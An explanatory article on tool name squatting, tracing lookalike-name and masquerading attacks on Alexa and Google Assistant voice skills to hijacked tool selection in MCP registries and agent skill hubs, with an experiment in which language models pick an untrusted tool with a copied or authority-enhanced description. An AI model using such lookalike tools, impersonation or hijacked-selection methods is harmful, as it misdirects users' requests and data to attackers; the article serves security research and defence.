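# Tool name squatting and hijacked tool selection: from voice skills to agent tool registries

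## How voice assistants and software agents choose third-party tools

Tool name squatting is the practice of publishing software under a name close or identical to another provider's, so that requests meant for that provider go to the squatter. It is possible wherever a machine uses a name or description to choose which program to run for a user. Voice assistants such as Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant do this when someone asks for a third-party application by name. Software agents, in which a language model uses outside tools to carry out a task, do it when the model selects a tool. In both cases, almost anyone can publish, and the user seldom sees the alternatives.

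One early case caused only annoyance. A user of "Phish Geek", an Alexa application with facts about the American rock band Phish, complained in a review that it talked about fish instead: "Some fish have fangs!" In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) took the review as a sign that Alexa had opened "Fish Geek", a separate application whose name sounds the same. This is one anecdote, and they had no clear evidence that anyone chose the name to catch Phish fans.

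This is a case of misbinding, in which one provider's tool carries out a request meant for another's. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) applies the term to agents, and only to requests that end up at an attacker's tool. A wider sense that includes accidents is more useful, since the Phish fan got the wrong application whether or not anyone intended it. Misbinding is then something that happens to a request, and an innocent coincidence of names can cause it many times. Squatting is something a publisher does, and it causes no misbinding if nobody triggers the squatted name.

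Older attacks resemble both the voice and the agent cases. Domain typosquatting relies on users mistyping a web address, whereas Alexa could misroute a request that the user had spoken correctly. Anbiaee and colleagues see package-name confusion as a closer match to the agent case. In that attack, a programmer or a build system fetches a stranger's code library because the name looks right. Package systems introduced authenticated publishers and signatures in response.

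### From a spoken request to a voice skill

Amazon calls these applications "skills", and Google called its own "actions". The term "voice skill" covers both and distinguishes them from agent skills. Amazon opened Alexa to outside developers in June 2015. By November 2017, Alexa had 23,758 voice skills and Google Assistant had 1,001, according to *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2018). *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021) found 90,194 different voice skills across seven of Amazon's national stores in January 2020.

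Zhang and colleagues analyze the command "Hey Google, talk to personal chef". "Hey Google" is the wake word, which prompts the speaker to capture what follows and send it to the vendor's cloud. "Talk to" is one of the trigger phrases the vendor defines, along with "open", "ask" and "start". "Personal chef" is the invocation name, which need not match the skill's name in the store. For example, the spoken name for the skill "Scryb" is "scribe", and for "The Dog Feeder" it is "the dog". Two voice skills that look quite different on their store pages can therefore compete for the same spoken words.

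In the cloud, speech recognition turns the recording into text, and the assistant looks for a voice skill whose invocation name fits. Because the assistant works from this transcript, a misheard word can send the request to the wrong skill. The cloud service interprets what the user wants using the intents (the actions the skill offers) and sample utterances (the sentence patterns that lead to each intent) that the skill's developer defined in advance. It then sends a structured request to the developer's web server, which never receives the raw audio. The server returns text, which the cloud service converts to speech for the speaker to play.

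That last step makes mistakes hard to notice. Alexa reads the replies of all skills in the same voice, as Lentzsch and colleagues describe, although developers can add their own recorded audio. A user who has landed in the wrong skill may therefore hear no change of speaker and can notice the mistake only from the content, as in the fish example.

Users do not have to name a skill to use it. In a post for developers, Amazon gave the example of a user who says "Alexa, remove an ink stain" when the best answer is a voice skill called Tide Stain Remover. A neural model called Shortlister first picks the most likely candidates from all available skills. A second network, HypRank, then reorders them using contextual signals. Developers could improve their skills' chances of being chosen through descriptions, keywords and categories, and through an interface that lets a skill report whether it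 can fulfil a particular request. According to the post, millions of customers a month used skills without saying an invocation name.

This part of Alexa resembles an agent's choice of tools more than choosing a skill by its spoken name does. In both, a trained model compares a request with what providers wrote about their own products. But Amazon also gave its model usage figures, ratings and reviews, and an ordinary tool definition has no field for any of these.

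### Auto-enabling

Until April 2017, Alexa users had to enable a voice skill before using it, much as they would install a phone app. They did this in the Alexa app or, from 2016, by voice, for example by saying "Alexa, enable Ted Talks". Pullen (2017), in *Amazon Just Made Alexa Easier to Use*, reported that "Alexa, open Ted Talks" now worked even if the user had never enabled the skill. Pullen welcomed the change because enabling had tied a voice product to a phone screen. Google Assistant already worked without this step.

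Auto-enabling means that when a spoken request matches a voice skill's invocation name, the assistant opens the skill even if the user never installed it. It is unclear how many Alexa skills this covered. Amazon described a list of "thousands of the most popular skills", chosen partly on customer numbers and ratings, and said that it was constantly adding more. Users still had to go to the app or the website first for skills that had a mature rating or needed a linked account or a parent's permission. Academic accounts describe broader coverage. Zhang and colleagues wrote that users could activate any skill in the store by calling its invocation name, and Lentzsch and colleagues, writing in 2021, described a general policy of enabling whatever skill matched the phrase.

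The difference matters for squatting because, if a skill had to be popular before Alexa would open it unasked, a newly published lookalike would first have had to attract users under its own name. According to the researchers' description, it faced no such requirement. The policy may have widened between the two dates, in which case both accounts are right.

### From a registry entry to a tool call

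Agents now commonly reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of an agent application that connects to servers. In July 2026 the protocol's maintainers announced that the main software kits for building servers and clients were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use the kits, but the announcement also included endorsements from Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Cloudflare.

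A question about the weather in New York serves as the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that deals with tools. The story begins some time before the question, when a provider lists a weather server in a registry and somebody finds it there and connects it. From then on the sequence is fairly mechanical:

1. The client asks the server what it offers, with a message called `tools/list`.
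2. The server returns a definition of each tool. Here the name is `get_weather`, the description is a line about current weather information for a location, and the input schema calls for one piece of text, a city or zip code.
3. The application gives these definitions to the language model along with the user's question.
4. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, in this case "New York".
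5. The client sends the tool's name and the arguments to the server in a second message, `tools/call`. The server does the work, and the client passes the result to the model, which answers the user or calls another tool.

The provider writes the entire tool definition, including the description that influences whether the model picks the tool. On Alexa, Amazon ran the store, the speech recognition and the matching. With MCP, the registry, the application and the model may each belong to a different organisation, and the matching happens inside whichever model the application uses.

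The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own interpretation of the request. It says that a human should always be able to refuse a call, and that applications should show which tools the model has and ask for confirmation. These are recommendations, and the protocol does not prescribe an interface, so one application may ask before every call and another may never ask. The protocol also does not reserve names across providers, so two connected servers can each offer a tool called `search`.

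Unlike an MCP server, which offers functions to call, an agent skill gives the agent written instructions for a kind of task, and sometimes code. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes packages that combine plain-language guidelines with executable scripts and a specification of the software environment they run in. An agent that loads such a package follows its instructions with whatever access the agent already has, and there may be no remote provider to call. If the agent chooses the wrong skill, it follows a stranger's instructions, perhaps for the rest of the task.

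### The registries in late 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project launched its official registry as a preview in September 2025, and the project's documentation page, *The MCP Registry*, still labels it a preview. The registry holds metadata about servers, while their code is kept in repositories or package stores elsewhere. Model Context Protocol (2025) presented it as a single source of truth about servers, with open code so that others could build compatible registries. Its backers are Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and the directory PulseMCP.

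Two recent papers give different counts of the servers in the MCP Registry. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the complete registry in August 2026 and found 21,643. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, a paper dated the same month, used a census of 24,135. A few days of growth or a different rule for what counts as one server might explain the gap.

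Both figures overstate what a user can run. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from those distributed as JavaScript packages that run on the user's own machine, and tried to connect to each without repairing anything. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages, while 37.5% never started and 13.3% failed because passwords or keys were missing.

Most listings are outside the official registry, in marketplaces run by companies, communities or individual enthusiasts. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) collected 368,754 valid listings from 17 of these marketplaces. After they merged entries that pointed to the same code repository, 124,267 servers remained, an average of about three listings each. They extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code.

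Vendors also keep directories for their own products, and these tend to be much smaller. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says the connectors directory for its Claude assistant lists over 950 servers. GitHub has an MCP registry where companies such as Dynatrace offer their servers to programmers. The coding agent Cline has a marketplace with about 200 entries.

The best-known registry for agent skills is ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread very quickly in the first half of 2026. A community list, *Awesome OpenClaw Skills*, put ClawHub at 5,705 skills on February 7, 2026. *After the Party* (2026), a study of three later snapshots and the project's development history, reports 61,990 skills covered by all three of the registry's security scanners, so the registry held at least that many. Another hub, skills.sh, is similar. *Demystifying Detectors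 Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) describes how both hubs show prospective users the results of automated security checks.

| Registry | Operator | What it lists | Size in 2026 | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official MCP registry | MCP project | MCP servers | 21,643 (August) | Kraishan |
| mcpmarket.cn | Lingxi Yidong | MCP servers | 137,327 listings | Tang and colleagues |
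| Glama | Glama LLC | MCP servers | 61,213 listings | Tang and colleagues |
| MCP World | Baidu | MCP servers | 45,340 listings | Tang and colleagues |
| Smithery | Clavia, Inc. | MCP servers | 10,338 listings | Tang and colleagues |
| Cline's MCP Marketplace | Cline Bot Inc. | MCP servers | 199 listings | Tang and colleagues |
| Claude connectors directory | Anthropic | MCP servers | over 950 (July) | Anthropic |
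| ClawHub | OpenClaw | Agent skills | at least 61,990 | *After the Party* |

The marketplace figures are counts of raw listings, including any duplicates and dead links. The largest marketplace has more entries than there are distinct servers across all 17, so many of its entries probably lead to the same code.

### Choosing at installation and choosing at run time

An agent can end up with the wrong provider's tool through a bad choice from the registry or through the model's bad choice among tools already connected. The information available for these two choices is quite different.

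Somebody browsing a registry sees server names, short descriptions and perhaps some sign of popularity, but often cannot see the tools. Kraishan checked all 72,606 version records in the official registry and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. Signs of popularity are also sparse, at least on ClawHub, where *After the Party* found that 77.86% of skills had neither a star nor a comment.

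The model, by contrast, gets the full tool definitions and usually nothing else. The tools it has to choose between can be very similar. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools from different servers that all send an email through Gmail, with names such as `send_gmail_message`, `send_via_gmail` and `gmail_send`. Some came from organisations and some from individuals, and the underlying projects had between 0 and 1,015 GitHub stars. Such overlap was common in their collection, where 74.1% of the tools had at least 20 functional alternatives. No agent has all of these connected at once, but a user with several general-purpose servers could easily have two or three that do the same job.

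Anbiaee and colleagues list three conditions for an attacker's tool to take over a request. The tool must be among those the client can see, compete with the legitimate tool on its visible description, and accept the arguments the client sends. The last two concern the model's choice. The first depends on an earlier decision to connect the server that provides the tool, without which even a close lookalike cannot take over the request.

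Auto-enabling let Alexa search the store and run a skill in response to a single spoken sentence. On the broad reading of the policy, every voice skill in the store was a candidate for every request. A squatter only had to get a skill published. That is not enough against an agent whose owner connects each server by hand, because a person has to install the squatter's server first.

The maker of an agent product decides whether to keep that barrier. The usual arrangement for MCP keeps it. Tang and colleagues describe users searching a catalogue and connecting a server, after which the model chooses among the available tools. Claude follows this pattern. According to Anthropic, in companies that use Claude's central sign-on feature, an administrator authorises a connector once and employees find it connected when they first log in. The administrator may know more about software than most colleagues,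 but if they choose a bad connector from the directory, every employee gets it.

OpenClaw partly hands the first choice to the agent. Its users can install a skill from ClawHub with a typed command or copy a folder into place. According to *Awesome OpenClaw Skills*, they can also paste a link to a skill's code repository into the chat and ask the agent to use it, and the agent then does the setup in the background. The person still supplies the link, so the agent installs the skill but does not yet discover it. However, the typed command needs little more than a skill's short name, and an agent with permission to run commands could issue it unasked.

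Researchers have also worked on tool discovery. MCP-Zero, which Tang and colleagues include in their survey of earlier work, retrieves tools on demand from a collection of 2,797. If the collection is fixed and vetted, the agent still chooses among known tools. If the agent used the same method on an open registry and had permission to install tools, it would be in roughly the same position as Alexa after April 2017, with every new entry in the catalogue a candidate for the next request.

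## Why spoken requests reached the wrong voice skill

A voice assistant can choose the wrong skill for a spoken request in two ways. Speech recognition may get the words wrong, or it may get every word right and the assistant may then take the wrong part of the sentence for the skill's name. Researchers measured both kinds of failure in 2018 and 2019 and found errors regular enough for an outsider to predict.

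### Errors that repeat

Kumar and colleagues tested which words Alexa gets wrong. Outsiders can't have Alexa transcribe audio files directly, so the researchers built a voice skill that only returned the text it received, and sent recordings through it. The recordings came from a linguistics collection of 188 single words, such as "dome" and "nectarine", spoken by 60 Americans, five men and five women from each of six dialect regions. Kumar and colleagues report 11,460 recordings, although 188 words from 60 speakers would make 11,280.

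They sent each recording 50 times, because Alexa did not always return the same text for the same file. Over 24 hours in January 2018 they collected 572,319 transcriptions, of which 68.9% were correct. Alexa probably did better on ordinary speech, since a single word has no sentence around it to help the recogniser. It got three of the words right every time and 9% wrong every time. The words it recognised worst were mostly short, such as "bean", "calm" and "coal".

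Consistent mishearing helps a squatter more than frequent mishearing, because a squatter has to register a lookalike in advance under one name, and it can catch only the requests that Alexa mistakes for that name. Alexa misheard "boil" every time, and in 94.3% of cases it heard "Boyle". It also misheard "unadvised" every time, but it produced 147 different wrong versions, so no single name would have caught many of the requests. The share of requests a lookalike can catch is roughly the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that take the most common form.

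Kumar and colleagues set the threshold at one half for both measures. Alexa misheard 24 of the 188 words more than half the time, and for each of these, a single wrong version made up more than half of the errors. By the multiplication above, a lookalike of any of these words could receive more than a quarter of the requests. Most of the other words were much safer. For 56.4% of the list, Alexa was usually right and its occasional errors followed no pattern.

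Most of the 24 consistent errors have simple causes. In eight, the spoken word and the word Alexa transcribed sound the same, such as "sail" and "sale". In another ten, they differ by a single sound, such as "wet" and "what". The researchers could not explain three of the errors, including "mill", which Alexa transcribed as "no".

Alexa tended to confuse particular sounds, so its errors on some words could be used to predict its errors on others. Kumar and colleagues modeled these confusions and predicted mistakes for 12,869 words outside the original list. The predictions were correct for 3,606 of them, about 28%. According to the same model, 72.5% of the distinct skill names in the Alexa store were in theory at risk. The real share was probably a good deal lower, since most of the word predictions were wrong.

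### From a misheard word to the wrong skill

In *Dangerous Skills* (2019), the final version of their 2018 study, Zhang, Mi and colleagues noticed that an assistant would still open the right skill after mishearing its name if the misheard name was close enough and no other skill had that name. Once another provider registers the misheard name, the assistant can open the wrong skill. In principle, a skill could work well for years even though Alexa constantly misheard its name, then lose its users the week a skill with the misheard name appeared.

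Kumar and colleagues tested whether registering the misheard name was enough to capture another skill's requests. They randomly split their speakers into two halves and used one half to find words that Alexa consistently misheard, this time finding 27. For each word, they built a target skill with the correct name and a lookalike with the misheard one. They then sent Alexa requests for the targets in the voices of the other 30 speakers, repeating each request five times. Of the 27 lookalikes, 25 captured at least one request.

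A lookalike skill counted as a success if it captured at least one request, which is easy to do in about 150 attempts. The skill "Maine" captured only 3.1% of the requests for "main", but it counts as a success just as "call" does, which captured every request for "coal". Even so, 18 of the 27 lookalikes captured more than half of the requests for their targets, and the median lookalike captured 67.9%. The other nine each captured less than 27%.

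The two complete failures show that transcription errors do not always predict which skill will open. "Louder" caught no requests because Alexa treats the word as a built-in command to raise the volume. "Boyle" also caught none, although Alexa had transcribed "boil" as "Boyle" in almost every recording, and the researchers could not explain why. They suspect that Alexa considers fewer possibilities when choosing between skills than when transcribing free speech. If so, the transcripts could understate the risk of opening the wrong skill for some names and overstate it for others.

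For ethical reasons, Kumar and colleagues kept all of these skills in a private developer environment. They had to assume that Alexa chooses between public skills in the same way, which they list as a limitation. In the store, a target might have had thousands of users and good ratings, which Alexa could have taken into account, and the lookalike would first have had to pass certification. The researchers also already knew that the 27 words were troublesome, so the experiment doesn't show how many skill names are vulnerable.

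The errors also differed between groups of speakers. Alexa transcribed women correctly 71.9% of the time and men 66.6% of the time. Some words caused consistent trouble only for speakers from one region, so a skill with a similar-sounding name could in theory target those speakers. For example, a skill called "feed" captured 59.0% of requests for "fade" from Mid-Atlantic speakers, compared with 14.7% overall. The similar-sounding skill captured significantly more requests from the targeted group in eight of 11 word pairs chosen by region and ten of 12 chosen by gender. With only ten speakers per region, one unusual voice could noticeably shift the regional figures.

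### Polite requests and the longest match

A request can also open the wrong skill when the assistant hears it correctly. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 156 owners of an Amazon Echo or a Google Home, the speakers that run the two assistants, and asked what they say to open a skill. More than 85% had at some point used a phrase more natural than the bare command, such as "open Sleep Sounds please". The researchers worried that people might tick "please" because they saw it in a multiple-choice list, so they also asked for examples in people's own words. Half of the Echo owners and 41% of the Google Home owners still used "please" at least once.

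An extra word matters because both assistants choose the longest match when more than one registered name fits the user's words. Without this rule, a store could contain both "cat facts" and "funny cat facts", but nobody could reach the second skill by name if the shorter name won. However, the rule doesn't separate a skill's name from the polite words around it. Once somebody registers a skill called "sleep sounds please", a polite request for "sleep sounds" fits that longer name better than the one the user meant.

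In this case the user has spoken correctly and the recogniser has transcribed every word correctly. Better models might prevent *skill squatting* by sound, which depends on a flaw in speech recognition, but even a perfect transcript would not show whether "please" is part of a skill's name.

Users also misspeak, much as they mistype web addresses. *SkillFence* (2022), a paper on a defence against such confusion, gives the example of a person who wants "the true bank skill" but asks for "the truth bank skill".

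Zhang and colleagues tested both routes in the laboratory. For the mishearing route, they randomly chose 100 skills from each store. Twenty people and two text-to-speech programs spoke the names to an Echo Dot and a Google Home Mini from one foot away in a quiet meeting room. When the assistant misheard a name every time, the researchers registered the misheard version as a lookalike in the platform's test mode and tried again. For the other route, they took ten skills from each store and made four lookalikes of each by adding an everyday word.

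| Laboratory result (Zhang and colleagues) | Alexa | Google Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands misheard, human speakers | 57.5% | 10.5% |
| Names misheard every time, average human speaker | 45 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Names misheard every time, synthetic voices | 17 of 100 with each voice | 7 and 4 of 100 |
| Lookalikes of those names that opened, synthetic voices | 10 and 12 of 17 | 4 of 7 and 2 of 4 |
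| Lookalikes with an added word that opened | 37 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

The lookalikes in the fourth row had names chosen because the assistant always misheard the original, so their success rates of around 60% would be misleading on their own. Of all 100 sampled skills, the synthetic voices opened a lookalike for 10 or 12 on Alexa and for 4 or 2 on Google Assistant. On Alexa, human speech was riskier than synthetic speech. Alexa got an average of 45 names per speaker wrong both times, and when the researchers tried five of these per person, more than half of the lookalikes opened.

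The added words almost always worked on Alexa. Google Assistant resisted three of the four kinds, apparently because Google filtered out suspicious words, but the researchers found the filter easy to bypass. Google Assistant still did better than Alexa on every measure in the table. Its store was far smaller at the time, but that cannot explain the difference in how often the two assistants misheard human speakers.

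### Four lookalikes in the live store

None of these test skills was open to the public. To see what real users would do, Zhang and colleagues published four skills in the Alexa store that resembled "Sleep and Relaxation Sounds", the store's most reviewed skill in November 2017. Users opened the original with the invocation name "sleep sounds". Three of the lookalikes had longer invocation names containing that phrase, and the fourth had the same invocation name as the original. All four played sleep sounds, but they offered only nine, compared with the original's 63, and their welcome messages were deliberately different. A fifth skill, "incredible fast sleep", served as a control because its name was unlikely to be confused with any other.

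The headline result is that the lookalikes received 21,308 commands from 2,699 users in a month. The detailed results cover three weeks and are much smaller, with 872 users for the four lookalikes, 200 for the control, and 9,582 requests in all. The 872 counts a person who used two lookalikes as two users. One more week would hardly explain the difference. All the evidence that people arrived by mistake comes from the smaller set.

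User numbers do not show whether people reached a lookalike skill because of its name. The control skill, whose name did not imitate another skill's, attracted 200 users, and two of the four lookalikes attracted fewer. People evidently find new skills in other ways too, perhaps by browsing the store.

Users' behaviour after opening a skill is more telling. Users of the lookalikes each made an average of 1.11 to 1.59 requests that the skill did not recognise, compared with 0.56 for the control. More than a fifth of these requests were for sounds that only the original offered. Users also quit the lookalikes immediately after opening them, an average of 0.33 to 0.73 times each, compared with 0.06 for the control. This is consistent with some users hearing an unfamiliar welcome message and realising that they had opened the wrong skill.

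The deployment is therefore good evidence that misbinding happened in the public store, where the lookalikes were certified and the popular original was still available. The rate is unknown because the researchers could not see how many requests reached the original during the same weeks. The deployment also doesn't show that any particular request was misdirected, since someone who asks for a sound found only in the original may simply like that sound.

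The choice of target is a further complication, because "sleep sounds" is a description as well as a name, and a tired person who says it may not care whose skill answers. If a user had no particular provider in mind, the request cannot have been misbound. People who ask for their bank by name do care, but the researchers did not publish a lookalike of a bank's skill. They also designed their skills not to collect private information, so the deployment did not measure how many users would have given any away. Kumar and colleagues built a working phishing attack using a lookalike of the American Express skill, but they did not try it on the public.

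### When the running skill poses as another

In voice masquerading, a skill that is already open impersonates another skill, or the assistant itself, and answers requests meant for it. *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2019), a review of security research, traces squatting to a weakness in how assistants select skills, and masquerading to users' mistaken ideas about how to switch between skills.

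Many users assume that the assistant will switch skills whenever they ask. When Zhang and colleagues studied the two assistants, each ran one skill at a time and passed it almost everything the user said. On Alexa this included "stop" and "cancel", and the skill was supposed to respond by closing itself. Alexa itself acted only on "exit". Yet 91% of the Alexa users surveyed said they used "stop", and only 14% said they used "exit". About a quarter of all respondents had tried to open another skill in the middle of a conversation with one, and about half had tried to change the volume.

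A malicious skill could exploit either habit. If a user asked for a different skill, it could impersonate that skill. If the user said "stop", it could say goodbye and keep listening. In the researchers' tests, a skill that had seemed to end stayed active for at least 102 seconds on Alexa and 264 seconds on Google Assistant, and longer if someone in the room kept talking.

The sleep-sound skills did none of this, but about one in 18 of the requests they received gave them the opportunity. Of the 9,582 requests, 52 were attempts to open something else and 485 were attempts to stop or cancel. Some users were so sure they could switch that they cursed Alexa when switching failed after several tries.

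Misbinding also occurs when a user in the middle of one skill asks for PayPal and the running skill answers in PayPal's place. This needs no lookalike name, so even perfect checks on new names would not prevent it. An attacker can also combine the two methods, using squatting to bring a user into a dishonest skill and masquerading to keep the user there.

### A milder result in 2021

Lentzsch and colleagues instead tested names already in the US store. They searched for pairs that sounded alike but differed in spelling, punctuation, spacing or wording, and picked 36. They then had Amazon's text-to-speech program speak the names to an Echo, using one account for one name in each pair and a second account for the other.

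In 28 of the 36 pairs, both accounts opened the same skill. In the other eight, Alexa found no matching skill and tried to handle the request itself. The skill that opened was usually the one with the conventional spelling. Alexa opened "flick finder" rather than "flic finder", "snake facts" rather than "snek facts", and names with American spellings rather than British ones. Punctuation was an exception, since Alexa opened "farmers market" rather than "farmer's market". Where the names differed only in spacing, Alexa opened the joined form in five of six pairs. In the sixth, it opened "world war two facts" rather than "worldwar two facts".

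This looks much less alarming than the earlier experiments, in which newcomers received most of the requests for some names. The choice of pairs probably explains part of the difference. Kumar and colleagues started from words that Alexa got wrong, so the lookalike always had the name that Alexa tended to recognise. Lentzsch and colleagues used pairs already in the store, and there Alexa often tended to recognise the more ordinary name. Both results fit a simple explanation, that the recogniser tends to transcribe a sound one way and the request goes to whichever provider has registered that version.

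On this account, a legitimate skill is fairly safe from sound-alikes if its name consists of ordinary words in their usual spelling and Alexa recognises those words reliably. A skill with an inventive spelling is much more vulnerable. For instance, Kumar and colleagues found both Snek Helper and Snake Helper in the store, and Snek Helper would presumably lose requests to Snake Helper. A provider can avoid the problem by registering a plainly spelled invocation name, as the provider of "Scryb" did.

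If both names in a pair always open the same skill, the result is mild for that skill but not for the other, which users cannot reach by saying its name, however carefully they speak.

The test was easier for Alexa in other ways too. It used a clear synthetic voice, and Zhang and colleagues had found that Alexa misheard people more than twice as often as it misheard synthetic voices. It also left out requests with added words, which had opened the wrong skill most reliably in the earlier work. Amazon may also have changed something in the meantime, which Lentzsch and colleagues offer as a possible explanation for why they found no systematic malicious squatting in the store. The test covered 36 pairs and did not repeat the older experiments, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was real.

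### Whether users can tell which skill is speaking

Misbinding would do less harm if people noticed it at once. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 28% of respondents said they had opened a skill they did not intend to open. This figure includes innocent accidents and leaves out mistakes that users didn't notice.

In *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*, Major, Huang and colleagues (2019) questioned 237 people, some of them students and the rest workers recruited online. About half owned an Alexa device. At first, 62.4% agreed that Amazon programs everything Alexa says. The researchers then explained that outside developers make many of the skills, and played clips of conversations with Alexa. After each clip, participants said whether they thought the skill was built in or came from a third party.

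Participants found the quiz show *Jeopardy* the easiest skill to identify as third-party, meaning not made by Amazon. 79.7% did so, probably because it used the recorded voice of the show's host. For a baseball-scores skill, 33.3% did. The hardest was a fake parental-controls skill written by the researchers, which 3.0% identified. In a separate test with audio messages, 88.6% believed a fake warning that the device had lost its Wi-Fi connection.

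Experience did not help. Of the 41 people who had owned an Alexa device for at least a year and used it several times a day, only nine (22.0%) identified the baseball skill. The group is small, but it also did slightly worse than average on the Wi-Fi message. Perhaps people who use Alexa for a long time without trouble learn to assume that anything said in its voice comes from Alexa itself.

These results only partly apply to squatting. Participants watched or listened to someone else's conversation and had to tell Amazon's own functions from outside skills, whereas a victim of squatting has to tell one outside skill from another. Telling two outside skills apart could be easier, because a regular user knows how a favourite skill normally greets them. The early departures from the sleep-sound skills suggest that some people did notice they had reached the wrong one. But the researchers had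 deliberately given those skills different welcome messages, and a dishonest publisher would have no reason to do the same.

Google Assistant announced a skill by name, played a short sound and spoke in a different voice from the skills. Zhang and colleagues imitated the announcement and the sound, and participants in their study could not detect the imitation. Because a skill can use the same audio channel as these cues, users can trust the cues only as far as they trust the skill.

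Users who do notice a problem may blame the wrong provider. The Phish fan, for example, complained in the reviews of the skill that had failed to open. *Smart Home Personal Assistants* lists this as a separate harm because a bad lookalike can ruin the reputation of the skill it imitates. Misplaced blame also means that the provider who could report the problem may see only a drop in use and some puzzling reviews.

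### What is particular to speech

Only spoken requests are affected by homophones, accents and the lack of a boundary between a skill's name and the polite words around it. An agent calls a tool by sending its exact name as text, so "coal" cannot be misheard as "call". Hearing every reply in one voice is also a problem specific to smart speakers, since a program with a screen can show which provider is answering.

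More generally, a voice assistant has to work out from ordinary language which skill a request is meant for. In the slides for their conference talk, Zhang and colleagues compare the assistant with a network router. Both have to pass messages to the right destination, and both choose the longest match. But each destination on a network has its own address, which every packet carries in a fixed place, while on Alexa several skills could share a name.

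Squatting becomes practical when a system repeatedly misinterprets a request in the same way, and when outsiders can discover the pattern by testing and then publish something that the misinterpreted request will select. Kumar and colleagues found such patterns using only a developer account and a collection of recordings, without knowing how Alexa worked internally. If the user cannot see which provider answered, the error can also go uncorrected for a long time. Both conditions for squatting can hold for an agent that chooses tools by reading their descriptions, provided that its language model makes mistakes as regular as Alexa's.

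## Why a language model may pick the wrong provider's tool

When an agent chooses a tool, the language model processes each tool's name, description and input schema together. It has no fixed rule for matching words to names, and speech recognition plays no part.

Researchers can observe some of this choice inside the model. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) averaged a model's hidden state, the numbers it has computed by the end of the prompt, over a few example requests for each tool. Adding the difference between two tools' averages to the hidden state switched the call from one tool to the other in 56–78% of tool pairs, across eight models. The averages also gave some warning of wrong calls before the model wrote them. The model therefore seems to have largely settled on a tool before it writes the call. Such a warning might reveal a poor choice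 of function, but it can't reveal the wrong provider if nothing in the prompt identifies the right one.

Models turn out to make regular mistakes, as Alexa did, but theirs depend less on the name.

### One request and two servers

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Anbiaee and colleagues, who connected a client to two MCP servers. The legitimate server offered a tool called `data_fetch_and_store`, which needs a dataset identifier and a destination to fetch a dataset and save it. The other server was untrusted and offered a single tool. Its operator controlled only that tool and its definition. Every request asked for the same harmless job on a mock dataset.

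The researchers varied three parts of the untrusted tool's definition:

- The name was either identical to the legitimate tool's name or unrelated to it.
- The description was unrelated, copied word for word, or "authority-enhanced", meaning that it described the same task but added claims of approval and security.
- The input schema was either compatible, so that the tool accepted the arguments the task needed, or incompatible, so that it asked for something unrelated.

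This makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions. In each condition, every model received ten wordings of the request, five times each, for 50 trials per model. The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3.

Five of the ten wordings were ordinary requests, and the other five stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. The difference matters because a person who only wants the job done may not mind which provider does it, as with the sleep sounds on Alexa. The second five are closer to what a user with a particular provider in mind would ask.

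The violation rate is the share of trials in which the model chose the untrusted tool. The clarification rate is the share in which it asked the user or declined to choose by itself. Every trial ran, so the model chose the legitimate tool in the rest. The table gives violation rates for eight conditions. The other four, all with an unrelated name, produced no violations.

| Name | Description | Schema | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Qwen | DeepSeek | Mean |
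| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | Unrelated | Incompatible | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Identical | Unrelated | Compatible | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Identical | Copied | Incompatible | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Identical | Copied | Compatible | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Identical | Authority-enhanced | Incompatible | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
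| Identical | Authority-enhanced | Compatible | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Unrelated | Copied | Compatible | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Unrelated | Authority-enhanced | Compatible | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

An identical name alone misled the models in only one of 250 trials, with GPT-5.4. On Alexa, by contrast, the invocation name largely determined which skill opened.

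When the description and the schema matched as well, the result was nearly the opposite. The five violation rates were 1.00, 0.06, 0.84, 1.00 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.78. In the other 55 of the 250 trials, Claude or Gemini asked for clarification, so no model ever chose the legitimate tool. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 went wrong every time, including on requests that stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

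Anbiaee and colleagues repeated requests to check whether a model gave the same answer each time. In this condition, those three models picked the same wrong provider on every repetition, making their errors as regular as Alexa's worst. The researchers therefore warn against treating consistent answers as a sign of safety.

### The effect of the input schema

The third and fourth rows of the table differ only in the schema. With the same name and description but an incompatible schema, the violation rate was zero for every model. A compatible schema raised the mean to 0.78. The likely reason is that the user has named a dataset and a destination, and a tool with no field for either is no use, even if its name is familiar. The models evidently use the schema as evidence of what a tool can do.

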